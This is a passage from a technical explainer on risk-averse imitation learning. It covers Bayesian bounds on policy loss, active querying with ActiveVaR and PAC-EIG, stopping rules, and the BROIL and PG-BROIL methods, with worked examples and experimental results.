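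The bound can also help improve a policy. In a small grid, a single demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. Under the most likely reward function, they were only slightly worse, so the optimal policy for that function crossed some red cells. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy one state at a time, always making the change that most reduced the bound at the 99% quantile, until the policy avoided red cells.

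The results were worse in a further 200 grid worlds where the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. With β between about 1 and 10, the bounds were accurate and still tighter than the feature-count bound. With β = 50, they were often below the true loss. Under the model with β = 50, an action that gives up 0.1 of return is about 150 times less likely than the best action, so the learner treats a random slip as strong evidence about the reward. At β = 5, the ratio is only 1.6. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations, so 50 wasn't unusual. The bound tightens as β increases, so overestimating the demonstrator's reliability makes the results look better.

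### Three different probabilities

The "95%" in a statement such as "the policy loses at most 0.25, with 95% confidence" could refer to either of two percentages in the method, and the statement leaves out a third probability.

The designer chooses the quantile level α, which is a share of the reward posterior. At 95%, the policy's loss is at or below the quantile under reward functions with a total posterior probability of 95%. The bound doesn't limit the loss under the remaining 5%. Brown and Niekum mention that CVaR could replace VaR in their framework, which would account for the size of those losses.

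The sampling confidence 1 − δ concerns error from the computer's random draws, which more computation can reduce without new demonstrations. To bound the 95% quantile, the learner must use the 99th smallest of 100 sampled losses, but with a million independent draws it can use the loss at about the 95.04th percentile of the sample.

The bound does not account for the probability that the posterior is sound, which requires that the demonstrator choose in the way the model assumes, that the prior be reasonable, and that the features include whatever the person cares about. In the verge example, a learner with the risk-neutral model would report a bound of zero for a policy that loses 3. Suppose a designer is 90% sure of the model and knows nothing about the loss if it is wrong. Even with unlimited draws, the designer can be only 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% sure that the loss is within the bound. Raising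 α to 99% increases this to 89.1%, and no choice of α gets it above 90%.

The 98% success rate in the grid worlds doesn't measure this probability, because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random from the set over which the learner had a uniform prior, and the demonstrations were optimal. The experiment shows that the calculation works when its assumptions are about right, and the test with noisy demonstrations shows what can happen when they aren't.

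### Asking for the most useful demonstration

A bound that is too high indicates that the learner needs more information, and the same calculation can show where. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) computes the bound separately for each possible starting state. Its algorithm, ActiveVaR, asks the person what to do in the state with the highest bound, updates the posterior and the policy, and repeats until no state's bound exceeds a threshold ε.

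An older method queries the state where the learner is least sure of the demonstrator's action, but the answer may not improve the policy. In one grid, every route from the rightmost cells crosses blue terrain. After querying one of these cells, the older method queries another cell beside the blue terrain, although the answer can't help the agent avoid it. ActiveVaR moves on to a cell beside yellow terrain, where the answer could change the route. In random 8×8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR also reduced policy loss faster than the older method.

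People may find it easier to criticize behaviour than to say what to do in an isolated situation, so in a second version of ActiveVaR, the robot shows what it would do from the riskiest state and the person marks the good and bad parts. A method that searched for the most informative run learned more from each critique, but it took 866 seconds to choose a run, compared with a hundredth of a second for ActiveVaR. ActiveVaR's advantage over random questioning was small when features were dense and almost any question was informative. In a grid with a barrier, where few starting states were informative, random questioning took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

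The same team applied ActiveVaR to a robot that sets a table. The robot generated 50 random arrangements of the objects and asked for a demonstration in the one with the highest bound on its loss. The loss was the distance between where the robot would put an object and where the person would, so the stopping threshold was easy to interpret. Across 100 simulated trials, choosing arrangements this way led to smaller errors than choosing them at random, and the bound stayed above the actual worst error.

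The state with the highest potential loss isn't always the best one to ask about, because the loss may come from a later decision. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states and two actions in each. In the first state, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. In the second state, one action earns 10 and the other −10. The learner knows these numbers but not which action earns which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the potential loss is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first. If each state is equally likely to be the start, a clear answer about the first state reduces the average loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while a clear answer about the second would reduce it to 1.

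The problem arises because the person labels a single action. If the person demonstrated a whole run from the first state, the run would continue into the second, which would answer both questions. Bajgar and colleagues suggest fixing the problem another way, by measuring only the loss that a state's own action causes. They still consider ActiveVaR a strong method, and it did about as well as their own in some of their experiments.

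### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

ActiveVaR stops when the bound falls below ε, but most people would find a threshold such as 0.3 units of reward hard to interpret. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the best policy's return. The result doesn't depend on the reward's scale, but adding a constant to both policies' returns still changes it. If the best policy earns 10 and the learner's earns 8, the loss is 20%, but adding 10 to both returns makes it 10%.

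Trinh and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the difference between the best policy's return and a random policy's:

normalized loss = (V* − V_π) / (V* − V_random)

The normalized loss is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a random one, and it does not change when the reward function is scaled or shifted. However, a reward function under which the best policy barely beats a random one carries the same weight as any other, so a trivial difference in return can count as a large loss. The robot declares its demonstrations sufficient when the VaR bound on the normalized loss is at most ε.

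They compared this rule with two simpler ones. Under the convergence rule, the robot declares sufficiency when the learned policy hasn't changed for a few demonstrations. Under the validation rule, it sets some demonstrations aside and declares sufficiency when the policy reproduces all of them. The tests used a grid world, a driving task, a lunar landing task and a task in which a robot avoids lava. The main measure was the F1 score, which is 1 if the robot declares sufficiency exactly when its true loss is below the threshold.

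In the grid world and the driving task, the VaR rule scored close to 1 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. Across all tasks, the two rules' F1 scores didn't differ significantly, so the VaR rule's advantage was that it needed fewer demonstrations. The convergence rule needed somewhat fewer demonstrations in these two tasks but was much less accurate. Trinh and colleagues point out that a policy may stop changing simply because new demonstrations repeat what earlier ones showed.

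The VaR rule also tolerated some mistakes by the demonstrator. False declarations of sufficiency stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and overall accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were. When the robot chose the states by ActiveVaR's rule, it needed 13% fewer of them.

Eleven people then taught a robot in the grid world and the driving task without knowing which rule it was using. The threshold for the normalized loss was 0.3.

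| | VaR rule | Convergence rule | Validation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states demonstrated, grid world | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Share of states demonstrated, driving | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Rating of the final policy (1 to 5), grid world | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Rating of the final policy (1 to 5), driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The differences in the number of demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The VaR rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from these people than from the simulated demonstrator, which gave optimal actions in random states. Trinh and colleagues think people chose more informative examples. If so, they were teaching the robot, not just performing the task, and the softmax model doesn't represent teaching. This mismatch caused no obvious harm here, but a study with 11 participants and two simple tasks couldn't have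 detected rare failures.

Trinh and colleagues also tested a rule for cases where an acceptable policy already exists. The robot stops once it is confident of improving on that policy by a given percentage. The rule was accurate in their tests, but it also has the offset problem because it divides by the existing policy's return. If the existing policy earns −10 and the new one earns −8, the formula gives an improvement of −20%.

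The stopping rules that rely on sampled reward functions also become less reliable with repeated checking. A robot that computes a bound with 95% sampling confidence after each of 20 demonstrations has 20 chances to get a bound that is too low by luck, and it stops at the first bound that meets the threshold. A simple precaution is to repeat the calculation with a larger, fresh set of draws before stopping.

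### A guarantee that the questions will end

None of these experiments proves that a learner's questions will ever bring the bound below the threshold, and for some methods they don't. Bajgar and colleagues tested a method that requests demonstrations wherever the person's actions are expected to be least predictable. Their grid contained a "jail" cell that the agent could never leave. All actions there are equally good, so a softmax demonstrator picks among them at random, and the method kept requesting demonstrations in the jail without learning anything.

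They instead aim for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its loss is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. This essentially amounts to requiring that the VaR of policy loss at level 1 − δ be no more than ε. So δ here is a tail share of the posterior, whereas in Brown and Niekum's work it is the chance of a sampling error.

The method, PAC-EIG, compares the learner's chosen action in each state with every alternative. The chosen action may be at least as good, worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by at least that much. PAC-EIG selects the starting state for the next demonstration that has the highest expected information gain about these comparisons. The expected gain from starting in the jail is zero. The method learned an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 versions of that grid.

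Bajgar and colleagues prove that the questions end, in three steps:

- A policy's total loss is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest loss from a single choice. So if no policy meets the PAC criterion, there is a state in which the learner's action has a probability of at least δ/S of being worse than the best one by ε(1 − γ) or more, where S is the number of states.
- The demonstrator would behave differently in that state depending on whether the learner's action is right or wrong, so a demonstration there provides at least a certain minimum of information on average.
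- The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep gaining that minimum forever.

With A actions per state, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

4·ln 3·A³(A − 1)⁴S² / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

This bound is extremely loose. For one experiment, on a 10×10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about nine trillion demonstrations. PAC-EIG often met the criterion within 50 single-action answers when it gave more weight to states the policy visits. In that grid, which had only two possible starting states, this weighted version did much better than ActiveVaR and the unweighted PAC-EIG. In 8×8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, PAC-EIG and ActiveVaR performed about equally well.

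These grids are small enough for accurate MCMC. In a lunar landing task with continuous states, Bajgar and colleagues combined ActiveVaR with QVIRL, their faster approximation to the posterior, and the combination clearly outperformed choosing questions at random. A different rule for choosing questions, used with the overconfident approximation AVRIL, stopped making progress in grid worlds after about ten questions.

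The PAC theorem also assumes that the learner knows β. Under its formula, a demonstrator with half the β may require about four times as many demonstrations when ε is small. A learner that overestimates β will draw stronger conclusions from each answer than it should, and may stop asking before its policy is good enough.

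## Computing a cautious policy with BROIL

A bound on policy loss can show that a policy is too risky, but it doesn't identify which policy to use instead. BROIL, the method of Brown and colleagues, finds one by optimizing conditional value at risk (CVaR). This can be written as a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Finding the policy with the best value at risk (VaR) is computationally hard, although computing the VaR of any one policy is easy.

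### Why VaR is easy to check and hard to optimize

Suppose a robot takes over caring for furniture from a person who always dusted it because they had no scrubbing brush, but the robot has one. The demonstrations contain no evidence about whether the person would have preferred scrubbing, so the robot still considers four hypotheses about the reward equally likely.

| Reward per step | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Hypothesis 4 |
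|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | 2 | 1 | 8 | −2 |
| Dusting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The discount factor is 0.75, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. There is only one state, so a policy is the probability of scrubbing at each step. The next table gives the expected returns of four policies under hypotheses 1 to 4, with VaR and CVaR for the worst half.

| Probability of scrubbing | Returns | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
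|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4, 8, 8 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 2, 4, 14, 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 4, 4, 20, 0 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 8, 4, 32, −8 | 9 | 8 | −2 |

Finding a policy's VaR only requires sorting its returns under the posterior samples. Brown (2020) did this with 200,000 samples in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When rewards are linear in the features, multiplying the sampled weights by the policy's feature counts gives all the returns at once.

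Optimizing VaR is harder because good policies can be far apart, with worse ones between them. Here, VaR is 8 for a robot that only dusts and 8 for one that only scrubs, but 4 for the two mixtures. A search that starts with dusting and makes small changes finds only worse policies, so it would never reach scrubbing, even if scrubbing were better. A larger problem can have a huge number of these local optima. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, warns that using VaR can paradoxically discourage diversification, as it does here. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because the CVaR of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of the CVaRs of its parts.

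There can be so many peaks because VaR ignores the tail, and the optimizer must choose which hypotheses to put there. With 2,000 posterior samples and a 5% tail, it can ignore any 100 of them. Maximizing the lowest return among the other 1,900 is then easy, but there are about 10¹⁷¹ ways to choose the 100. Integer programming can avoid trying them all, but *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario-based Value-at-Risk* notes that finding the optimum gets harder as the number of scenarios grows.

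Delage and Mannor (2010) showed in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this is true even when only the rewards are uncertain, but Delage and Mannor found an efficient solution for Gaussian rewards. A policy's return is then normally distributed, and its 5% quantile, the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, has no separate peaks. However, the posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning are generally not Gaussian. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) instead approximates the solution by planning for the worst case over a set of models.

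Optimizing CVaR also puts a lower bound on VaR, since CVaR is never above VaR when both measure returns. A policy with a CVaR of 3 has a VaR of at least 3. The policy with the best CVaR may not have the best VaR, though. In the table, its VaR is 4, half that of constant scrubbing. But constant scrubbing earns −8 under hypothesis 4, which its VaR doesn't reflect.

### Building the linear program

BROIL describes a policy by its occupancies instead of its action probabilities. The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The expected return under a reward function R is the sum of u(s, a)·R(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in u. It would generally be a complicated function of the action probabilities.

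Occupancies have to be consistent with how the environment works. For every state s, they must satisfy a flow constraint:

Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ·Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′)·u(s′, a′)

The left side is the total discounted number of visits to s. The right side is the probability of starting in s plus the discounted number of arrivals from all states, including s. Any list of nonnegative numbers that satisfies these constraints gives the occupancies of some policy. For the furniture robot, the only constraint is u(scrub) + u(dust) = 1 + 0.75·(u(scrub) + u(dust)), so the two occupancies add up to 4.

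The learner then draws reward functions R₁, …, R_N from the posterior. Let ψ_i be the policy's performance under R_i, measured as either return or baseline regret. Baseline regret subtracts the demonstrator's return under R_i, which doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so both measures are linear in u.

For CVaR, BROIL uses a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev. If q is the tail share (1 − α in the notation of Brown and colleagues), then

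CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1/q)·(1/N)·Σ_i max(0, σ − ψ_i)]

The formula sets a threshold σ and subtracts a penalty for every sample that falls short of it. Raising σ increases the result as long as less than a share q of the samples lies below it. Once more than that share lies below, the penalty grows faster than σ. For a robot that scrubs a quarter of the time, the returns are 2, 4, 14 and 4, and q is 1/2. A threshold of 2 gives 2 − 0 = 2, a threshold of 4 gives 4 − 2·(2/4) = 3, and a threshold of 8 gives 8 − 2·(14/4) = 1. The maximum is 3, which equals the average of the two lowest returns.

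The optimizer can choose the threshold σ and the policy together, so it doesn't have to list the hypotheses in the tail. The best σ is a VaR, and CVaR is the value of the formula at that σ. Rockafellar points out that when an optimization problem changes, its best value generally behaves much better than the point where that value occurs.

The expression max(0, σ − ψ_i) isn't linear, but a new variable z_i can replace it, with the constraints z_i ≥ 0 and z_i ≥ σ − ψ_i. The optimizer makes z_i as small as these constraints allow, which is exactly the shortfall. The complete program is:

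maximize λ·(1/N)·Σ_i ψ_i + (1 − λ)·[σ − (1/(qN))·Σ_i z_i]

over u ≥ 0, z ≥ 0 and σ, subject to the flow constraints and z_i ≥ σ − ψ_i for every sample.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the learner maximizes the posterior mean, and at λ = 0 it considers only CVaR. To get a policy from the solution, the learner divides each occupancy by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = u(s, a) / Σ_a′ u(s, a′)

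*Supplementary Materials for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) has a sign error in its expanded version of the program. It has a plus sign before the sum of the z_i, which should be a minus sign, as in the main paper's formula. With a plus sign, larger shortfalls would improve the score, and the program would have no finite solution for any λ below 1.

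The program has one variable per state-action pair, one per posterior sample, and σ. On a laptop, it took an average of 119 seconds for a 60×60 grid, not counting the time to sample the posterior. Brown and colleagues contrast this with two hours for an earlier CVaR method on a grid of similar size. However, that method deals with outcome risk under a known reward function, which is a different and harder problem because the occupancies don't determine the tail of the outcomes.

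The program also requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. If the transition probabilities are uncertain too, a policy has different occupancies under different hypotheses, so a single u can't represent them all. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that even maximizing the mean is then NP-hard. For continuous tasks with unknown dynamics, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) optimizes the same objective by gradually improving a policy.

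### Solving the furniture example

As the probability of scrubbing goes from 0 to 1, the robot's mean return rises linearly from 5 to 9. CVaR for the worst half is piecewise linear, with breaks at 1/4 and 1/2, where the pair of worst hypotheses changes. One of the four policies in the table must therefore have the highest score.

| Probability of scrubbing | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 0 |
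|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.8 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 6 | 4.8 | **3** |
| 1/2 | 7 | **5.0** | 2 |
| 1 | **9** | 4.6 | −2 |

The risk-neutral robot always scrubs. At λ = 0.6, the best occupancies are 2 for scrubbing and 2 for dusting, so the robot does each half the time. At λ = 0, the best occupancies are 1 and 3, so it scrubs a quarter of the time. The policy changes only when λ passes 1/2 or 2/3, so many values of λ produce the same behaviour.

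Even the most cautious robot does some scrubbing, because dusting earns nothing under hypothesis 1. Randomizing between the two gives a CVaR of 3, compared with 2 for the best policy that doesn't randomize.

A designer might still prefer a robot that behaves predictably, but searching only for deterministic policies can be much harder. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study a related worst-case problem in which the rewards of only a limited number of states can differ from their estimates. An efficient method for finding the best randomized policy already existed, but they show that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, even if only a single reward at the end of a run can differ.

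Randomizing helps here because BROIL averages over chance before it applies CVaR. Suppose the robot instead makes the choice only once, by a random draw, and the whole return depends on it. Under hypothesis 4, it earns either 8 or −8, but BROIL still counts this as the average, 4. If the designer pools chance and reward uncertainty and applies a single CVaR, scrubbing with probability 1/4 scores 1, while always dusting scores 2. With a pooled CVaR, randomizing a one-off choice never beats the better of the two actions. So BROIL's hedging suits tasks with many small decisions better than tasks with one large decision.

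### Machine replacement

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a planning problem without demonstrations. A factory machine goes through four states as it ages. In each state, the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement has a normally distributed cost. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but it follows a gamma distribution whose tail gets longer as the machine ages. The discount factor was 0.95, and the machine was equally likely to start in any state. The learner sampled 2,000 reward functions from the prior, and CVaR covered the worst 1%.

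At λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. Replacement becomes more common as λ falls. At λ = 0, the policy sometimes replaces parts in the second and third states and always does in the fourth. The intermediate policies have slightly lower expected return but much better CVaR.

This is the desired behaviour, and it shows that the optimizer works when the distribution over rewards is right. But the worst 1% of 2,000 samples is only 20 reward functions, and the optimizer picks the policy that does best on these 2,000 samples, so the policy's CVaR on them will tend to be too favourable. Evaluating the finished policy on fresh samples would give a fairer estimate.

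The distribution over starting states also affects BROIL's policy, because BROIL averages the return over starting states before it applies CVaR. The best action for an old machine can therefore depend on how often machines start out new. With a single known reward function, the same policy can be optimal from every starting state.

### An ambiguous demonstration

The second experiment used a small grid of white and red cells with an exit in the bottom right corner. The learner wasn't given the reward for either colour. It had one demonstration, which stayed on white cells and ended at the exit. This suggested that red was worse than white, but not by how much. The demonstrator never visited the top right part of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and used CVaR over the worst 5%.

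At λ = 0, the learner avoids red completely under the baseline regret objective, but takes a shortcut through a red cell on the far right under the return objective. At λ = 1, both objectives produce the same policy, which also takes a shortcut through red. They agree because the demonstrator's mean return is a constant, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy has the best mean.

A simplified version shows why the two cautious policies differ. Suppose the shortcut crosses one red and two white cells, while the detour and the demonstrator's path each cross six white cells. There are two hypotheses, and discounting doesn't matter.

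| | White costs 0.6, red costs 0.8 | White costs 0.1, red costs 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the shortcut | −2.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Return of the detour | −3.6 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| Baseline regret of the shortcut | 1.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Baseline regret of the detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Returns are lowest under hypotheses in which every cell carries a large penalty, and the best policy is then to leave quickly, even across red cells. The demonstrator also does badly under those hypotheses, so they matter much less for baseline regret. The remaining risk is that red cells are far worse than white ones, since a learner that crossed them would incur a penalty that the demonstrator avoided.

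Brown and colleagues call the return version the "robust" objective, but someone who worries about the red cells would probably call the other policy robust. Each policy is optimal for the worst 5% by its own measure. Such policies can differ widely. At λ = 0, the furniture robot scrubs a quarter of the time if it is cautious about return, never if it is cautious about baseline regret, and always if it is cautious about policy loss, which would fit into the same linear program. Under baseline regret, it never scrubs because constant scrubbing does worse than the person's dusting by an average of 8 over the worst half of hypotheses, and scrubbing part of the time does worse than dusting in proportion to the amount of scrubbing. Under policy loss, it always scrubs because the average loss over the worst half is 8 for scrubbing and 16 for dusting. Calling a policy "robust" is therefore not very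 informative without specifying the quantity, the tail share and λ. How the designer fixes the offset and scale of the rewards can matter too.

The robust policy also differs from the demonstration in one state. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator model, which used β = 10 and so allowed for occasional mistakes, though one reviewer had suspected that the planner was indifferent between two actions there. With a much larger β, the policy matches every demonstrated action. The assumed reliability of the demonstrator therefore affects the cautious policy as well as the posterior.

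### Maximum entropy and LPAL

Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with two older methods in the same grid. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, is designed to match the demonstrator's feature counts while keeping behaviour as random as possible. Its policy sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL, a linear-programming method that Umar Syed, Michael Bowling and Robert Schapire published in the same year, maximizes the learner's advantage over the demonstrator under the worst possible weights. Its policy avoided red cells but was very random and didn't always reach the exit quickly.

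BROIL with baseline regret had a better mean and a better CVaR than either method. However, the comparison scored every policy on the posterior that BROIL optimizes against. If the samples are the same, no policy can have a better CVaR than BROIL at λ = 0, so only the size of the difference is informative. A reviewer praised the experiment as fair because it didn't pick one "true" reward function. This does prevent a convenient choice of reward, but it also means that the experiment can't show how good the posterior was.

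LPAL was also at a disadvantage. The original method assumes that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. Brown and colleagues removed this assumption and allowed weights of either sign, provided that their absolute values add up to at most 1. The worst case is then the largest difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's feature counts in either direction, so the learner loses points for crossing fewer white cells as well as for crossing more. It can do no better than copy the demonstrator's counts exactly. If both colours had been known to have negative weights, the learner would not have lost points for leaving sooner. The experiment illustrates what happens when a worst-case method ignores the evidence in the demonstrations, but it doesn't test LPAL as its designers intended it to be used.

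### Safer than the demonstrations?

Brown and colleagues say that BROIL's policies can be safer than the demonstrations, which is true only in a specific sense. A learner that copies the demonstrator has a baseline regret of 0 under every hypothesis. If the learner can copy the demonstrator, the optimal policy at λ = 0 must do at least as well, so its average baseline regret over the worst 5% of the posterior is 0 or higher.

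The guarantee gets weaker as λ rises, because a higher mean can compensate for a worse tail. At λ = 0.7, a furniture robot that is cautious about baseline regret always scrubs. Its mean advantage over the person is 4 and its CVaR is −8, so its score is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 8 = 0.4. That beats copying the person, which scores 0, even though the robot's tail outcomes are much worse than the person's.

The return objective gives no such guarantee, even at λ = 0. The robot that scrubs a quarter of the time has a CVaR of 3, compared with 2 for the person's dusting, so it is safer by this measure. But under hypothesis 4, where scrubbing does damage, its return is 4 lower than the person's.

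Baseline regret also has a practical problem. If the few runs the learner saw were lucky or started in unusually good places, there may be no available policy that matches their feature counts, and then the argument that copying scores 0 no longer applies.

All of these comparisons use expected returns. Suppose one policy has one near-collision on every trip, and another has ten near-collisions on every tenth trip and none on the others. If the policies are otherwise identical and there is no discounting, their expected feature counts are the same, so BROIL gives them the same score under every linear reward function, at every λ. A demonstrator who took care to avoid very bad trips might therefore be much safer than BROIL's policy in a way that BROIL can't measure.

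The posterior comes from a model that assumes the demonstrator is risk-neutral about outcomes. In the verge example, this assumption misled even a learner that considered only the worst hypothesis, so BROIL would make the same mistake. Neither published experiment could have revealed this problem. The machine replacement task had no demonstrator, and movement in the grid was deterministic, so the best route would have been the same for a risk-averse demonstrator as for a risk-neutral one.

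Brown and colleagues state that BROIL "does not guarantee safety". They explain that it is robust to the agent's uncertainty about its learned representation of the reward, but that the resulting policy may not match people's intuitions about safe behaviour.

The NeurIPS reviewers made similar points in their published reviews of the paper by Brown and colleagues, which the conference accepted in 2020. One called misspecification of the prior the key issue and wasn't convinced that CVaR was the best way to adjust caution. Another asked for evidence of how the method performs when the distribution over rewards is wrong, and a third asked how errors in the MCMC samples affect the final policy. The reviewers also described the experiments as small, and one suggested testing the planner on larger problems with hand-written distributions over rewards.

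The timing tests include problems with thousands of states, which addresses part of the criticism about scale. Brown and colleagues also report very similar results across a range of values for β. This is a useful check on misspecification, but every value of β still describes a risk-neutral demonstrator.

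## Cautious policies in larger problems

BROIL's linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. The sampler that supplies its posterior also has to solve the decision problem again for every reward function it evaluates. Neither method is practical for a robot that has a continuous range of positions and must learn by trial what its motors do. Larger problems need another way to optimize the policy and a posterior that takes less computation.

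### A posterior from comparisons

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, made the posterior cheaper by using a different kind of evidence. Their method, Bayesian REX, takes pairs of recorded runs and a judgement of which run in each pair is better. If R(τ) is the total reward of run τ, the probability that a person prefers run j to run i is

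exp(β·R(τ_j)) / (exp(β·R(τ_i)) + exp(β·R(τ_j)))

This is the softmax model again, applied to the totals of two finished runs instead of the Q-values of actions. Computing a Q-value requires planning because it depends on the best future behaviour, while computing the total for a finished run only requires addition.

For games that the learner sees as images, a pre-trained neural network turns each image into a short list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The learner adds up the features of each run once, and then testing a new set of weights takes very little arithmetic. Bayesian REX can draw 100,000 reward functions from the posterior in five minutes on a laptop. However, the posterior covers only the weights, so it leaves out uncertainty about whether the features are the right ones.

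### One update of policy-gradient BROIL

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* keeps BROIL's objective, which is λ times the posterior mean plus 1 − λ times CVaR, but improves the policy by trial and error. An ordinary policy-gradient method runs the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than usual, and makes those actions more likely. The new method, PG-BROIL, does this for many reward functions at once:

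1. It runs the current policy several times.
2. It scores every run under every sampled reward function R_i, and averages over the runs to get the policy's return v_i under each function.
3. It finds the threshold σ in the CVaR formula by trying each v_i.
4. It gives each R_i a weight, which is the function's probability times λ + (1 − λ)/q if v_i is at or below σ, and its probability times λ otherwise. Here q is the tail share.
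5. It adds up each action's advantage under all the functions, using these weights. Actions with a positive total become more likely.

PG-BROIL uses the same runs to evaluate every reward function, so it needs more computation than an ordinary policy gradient method but no more experience. Step 2 averages over chance before considering the tail, so PG-BROIL, like BROIL, is risk-averse about the reward function but risk-neutral about chance.

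In one experiment, a simulated robot must reach a goal, and the direct route crosses a gray region where each step adds an unknown amount b to the reward. (The printed reward formula subtracts b, but the accompanying text describes the region as favourable on average, which is true only if b is added.) The mean of b is +5, and CVaR covers the worst 4%. Suppose the current policy averages two steps per run in the gray region and loses 100 per run for its distance from the goal.

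| b | Probability | Return of the policy | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 0.05 | −1,100 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| −40 | 0.05 | −180 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0.2 | −100 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 0.3 | −20 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The threshold σ is −1,100, so only the first hypothesis is in the tail. The weighted value of another gray step is +5 at λ = 1 (risk-neutral) and −310 at λ = 0.5 (cautious). If an action adds one gray step but saves 20 in distance, the risk-neutral update makes it more likely, since 20 + 5 is positive, while the cautious update makes it much less likely.

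At λ = 0.5, the weights add up to 1.125 instead of 1 because the published rule counts all of a hypothesis with probability 5%, when the tail should include only the worst 4% of cases. The correct weight for b = −500 is 0.525, which makes a gray step worth −247.5. The error grows when there are few hypotheses. In another experiment, a cart balances a pole on a track, and its reward is b times its position, with seven equally likely values of b from −1 to 0.2. The worst 5% then lies within a single hypothesis of probability 1/7, so the rule gives the tail 2.9 times its proper weight. For a cart standing still, the left side of the track has the higher score whenever λ is above 0.33, but the published update pushes the cart left only when λ is above 0.59. Counting only the part of the last hypothesis that fits in the tail corrects the error.

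In both experiments, lower values of λ generally gave a better CVaR and a lower mean. The robot went straight through the gray region at high λ and almost entirely avoided it at low λ. But training became unstable near λ = 0. In the gray-region task, the policy trained at λ = 0 had a lower mean and a worse CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. Training at λ = 0 optimizes only CVaR, so it should have produced the best CVaR, and the optimizer failed to find that policy. At λ = 0, each update uses only the hypotheses currently in the tail, and these can change abruptly as the policy changes. The linear program doesn't have this problem, because it finds the best policy directly.

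### Picking up trash and reaching for a target

The next experiments used posteriors from Bayesian REX. In TrashBot, a simulated robot had to pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the gray area around it. The learner had three pairs of human demonstrations, with the better one in each pair marked, and three features: being in the white area, being in the gray area and picking up trash. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm had to bring its tip to a target. The demonstrations never entered one region of the table, and in the new task that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

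The comparison included five other methods. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions. GAIL is generative adversarial imitation learning, and RAIL, by Santara and colleagues, adds a CVaR term to it. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) optimizes the single most likely reward function, and Bayesian REX optimizes the posterior mean reward.

| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in gray area | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in unknown region |
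|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| PBRL | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

PG-BROIL also did best in the Atari game Boxing, where it landed an average of 23.9 more hits than it received. No other method averaged more than 1.7.

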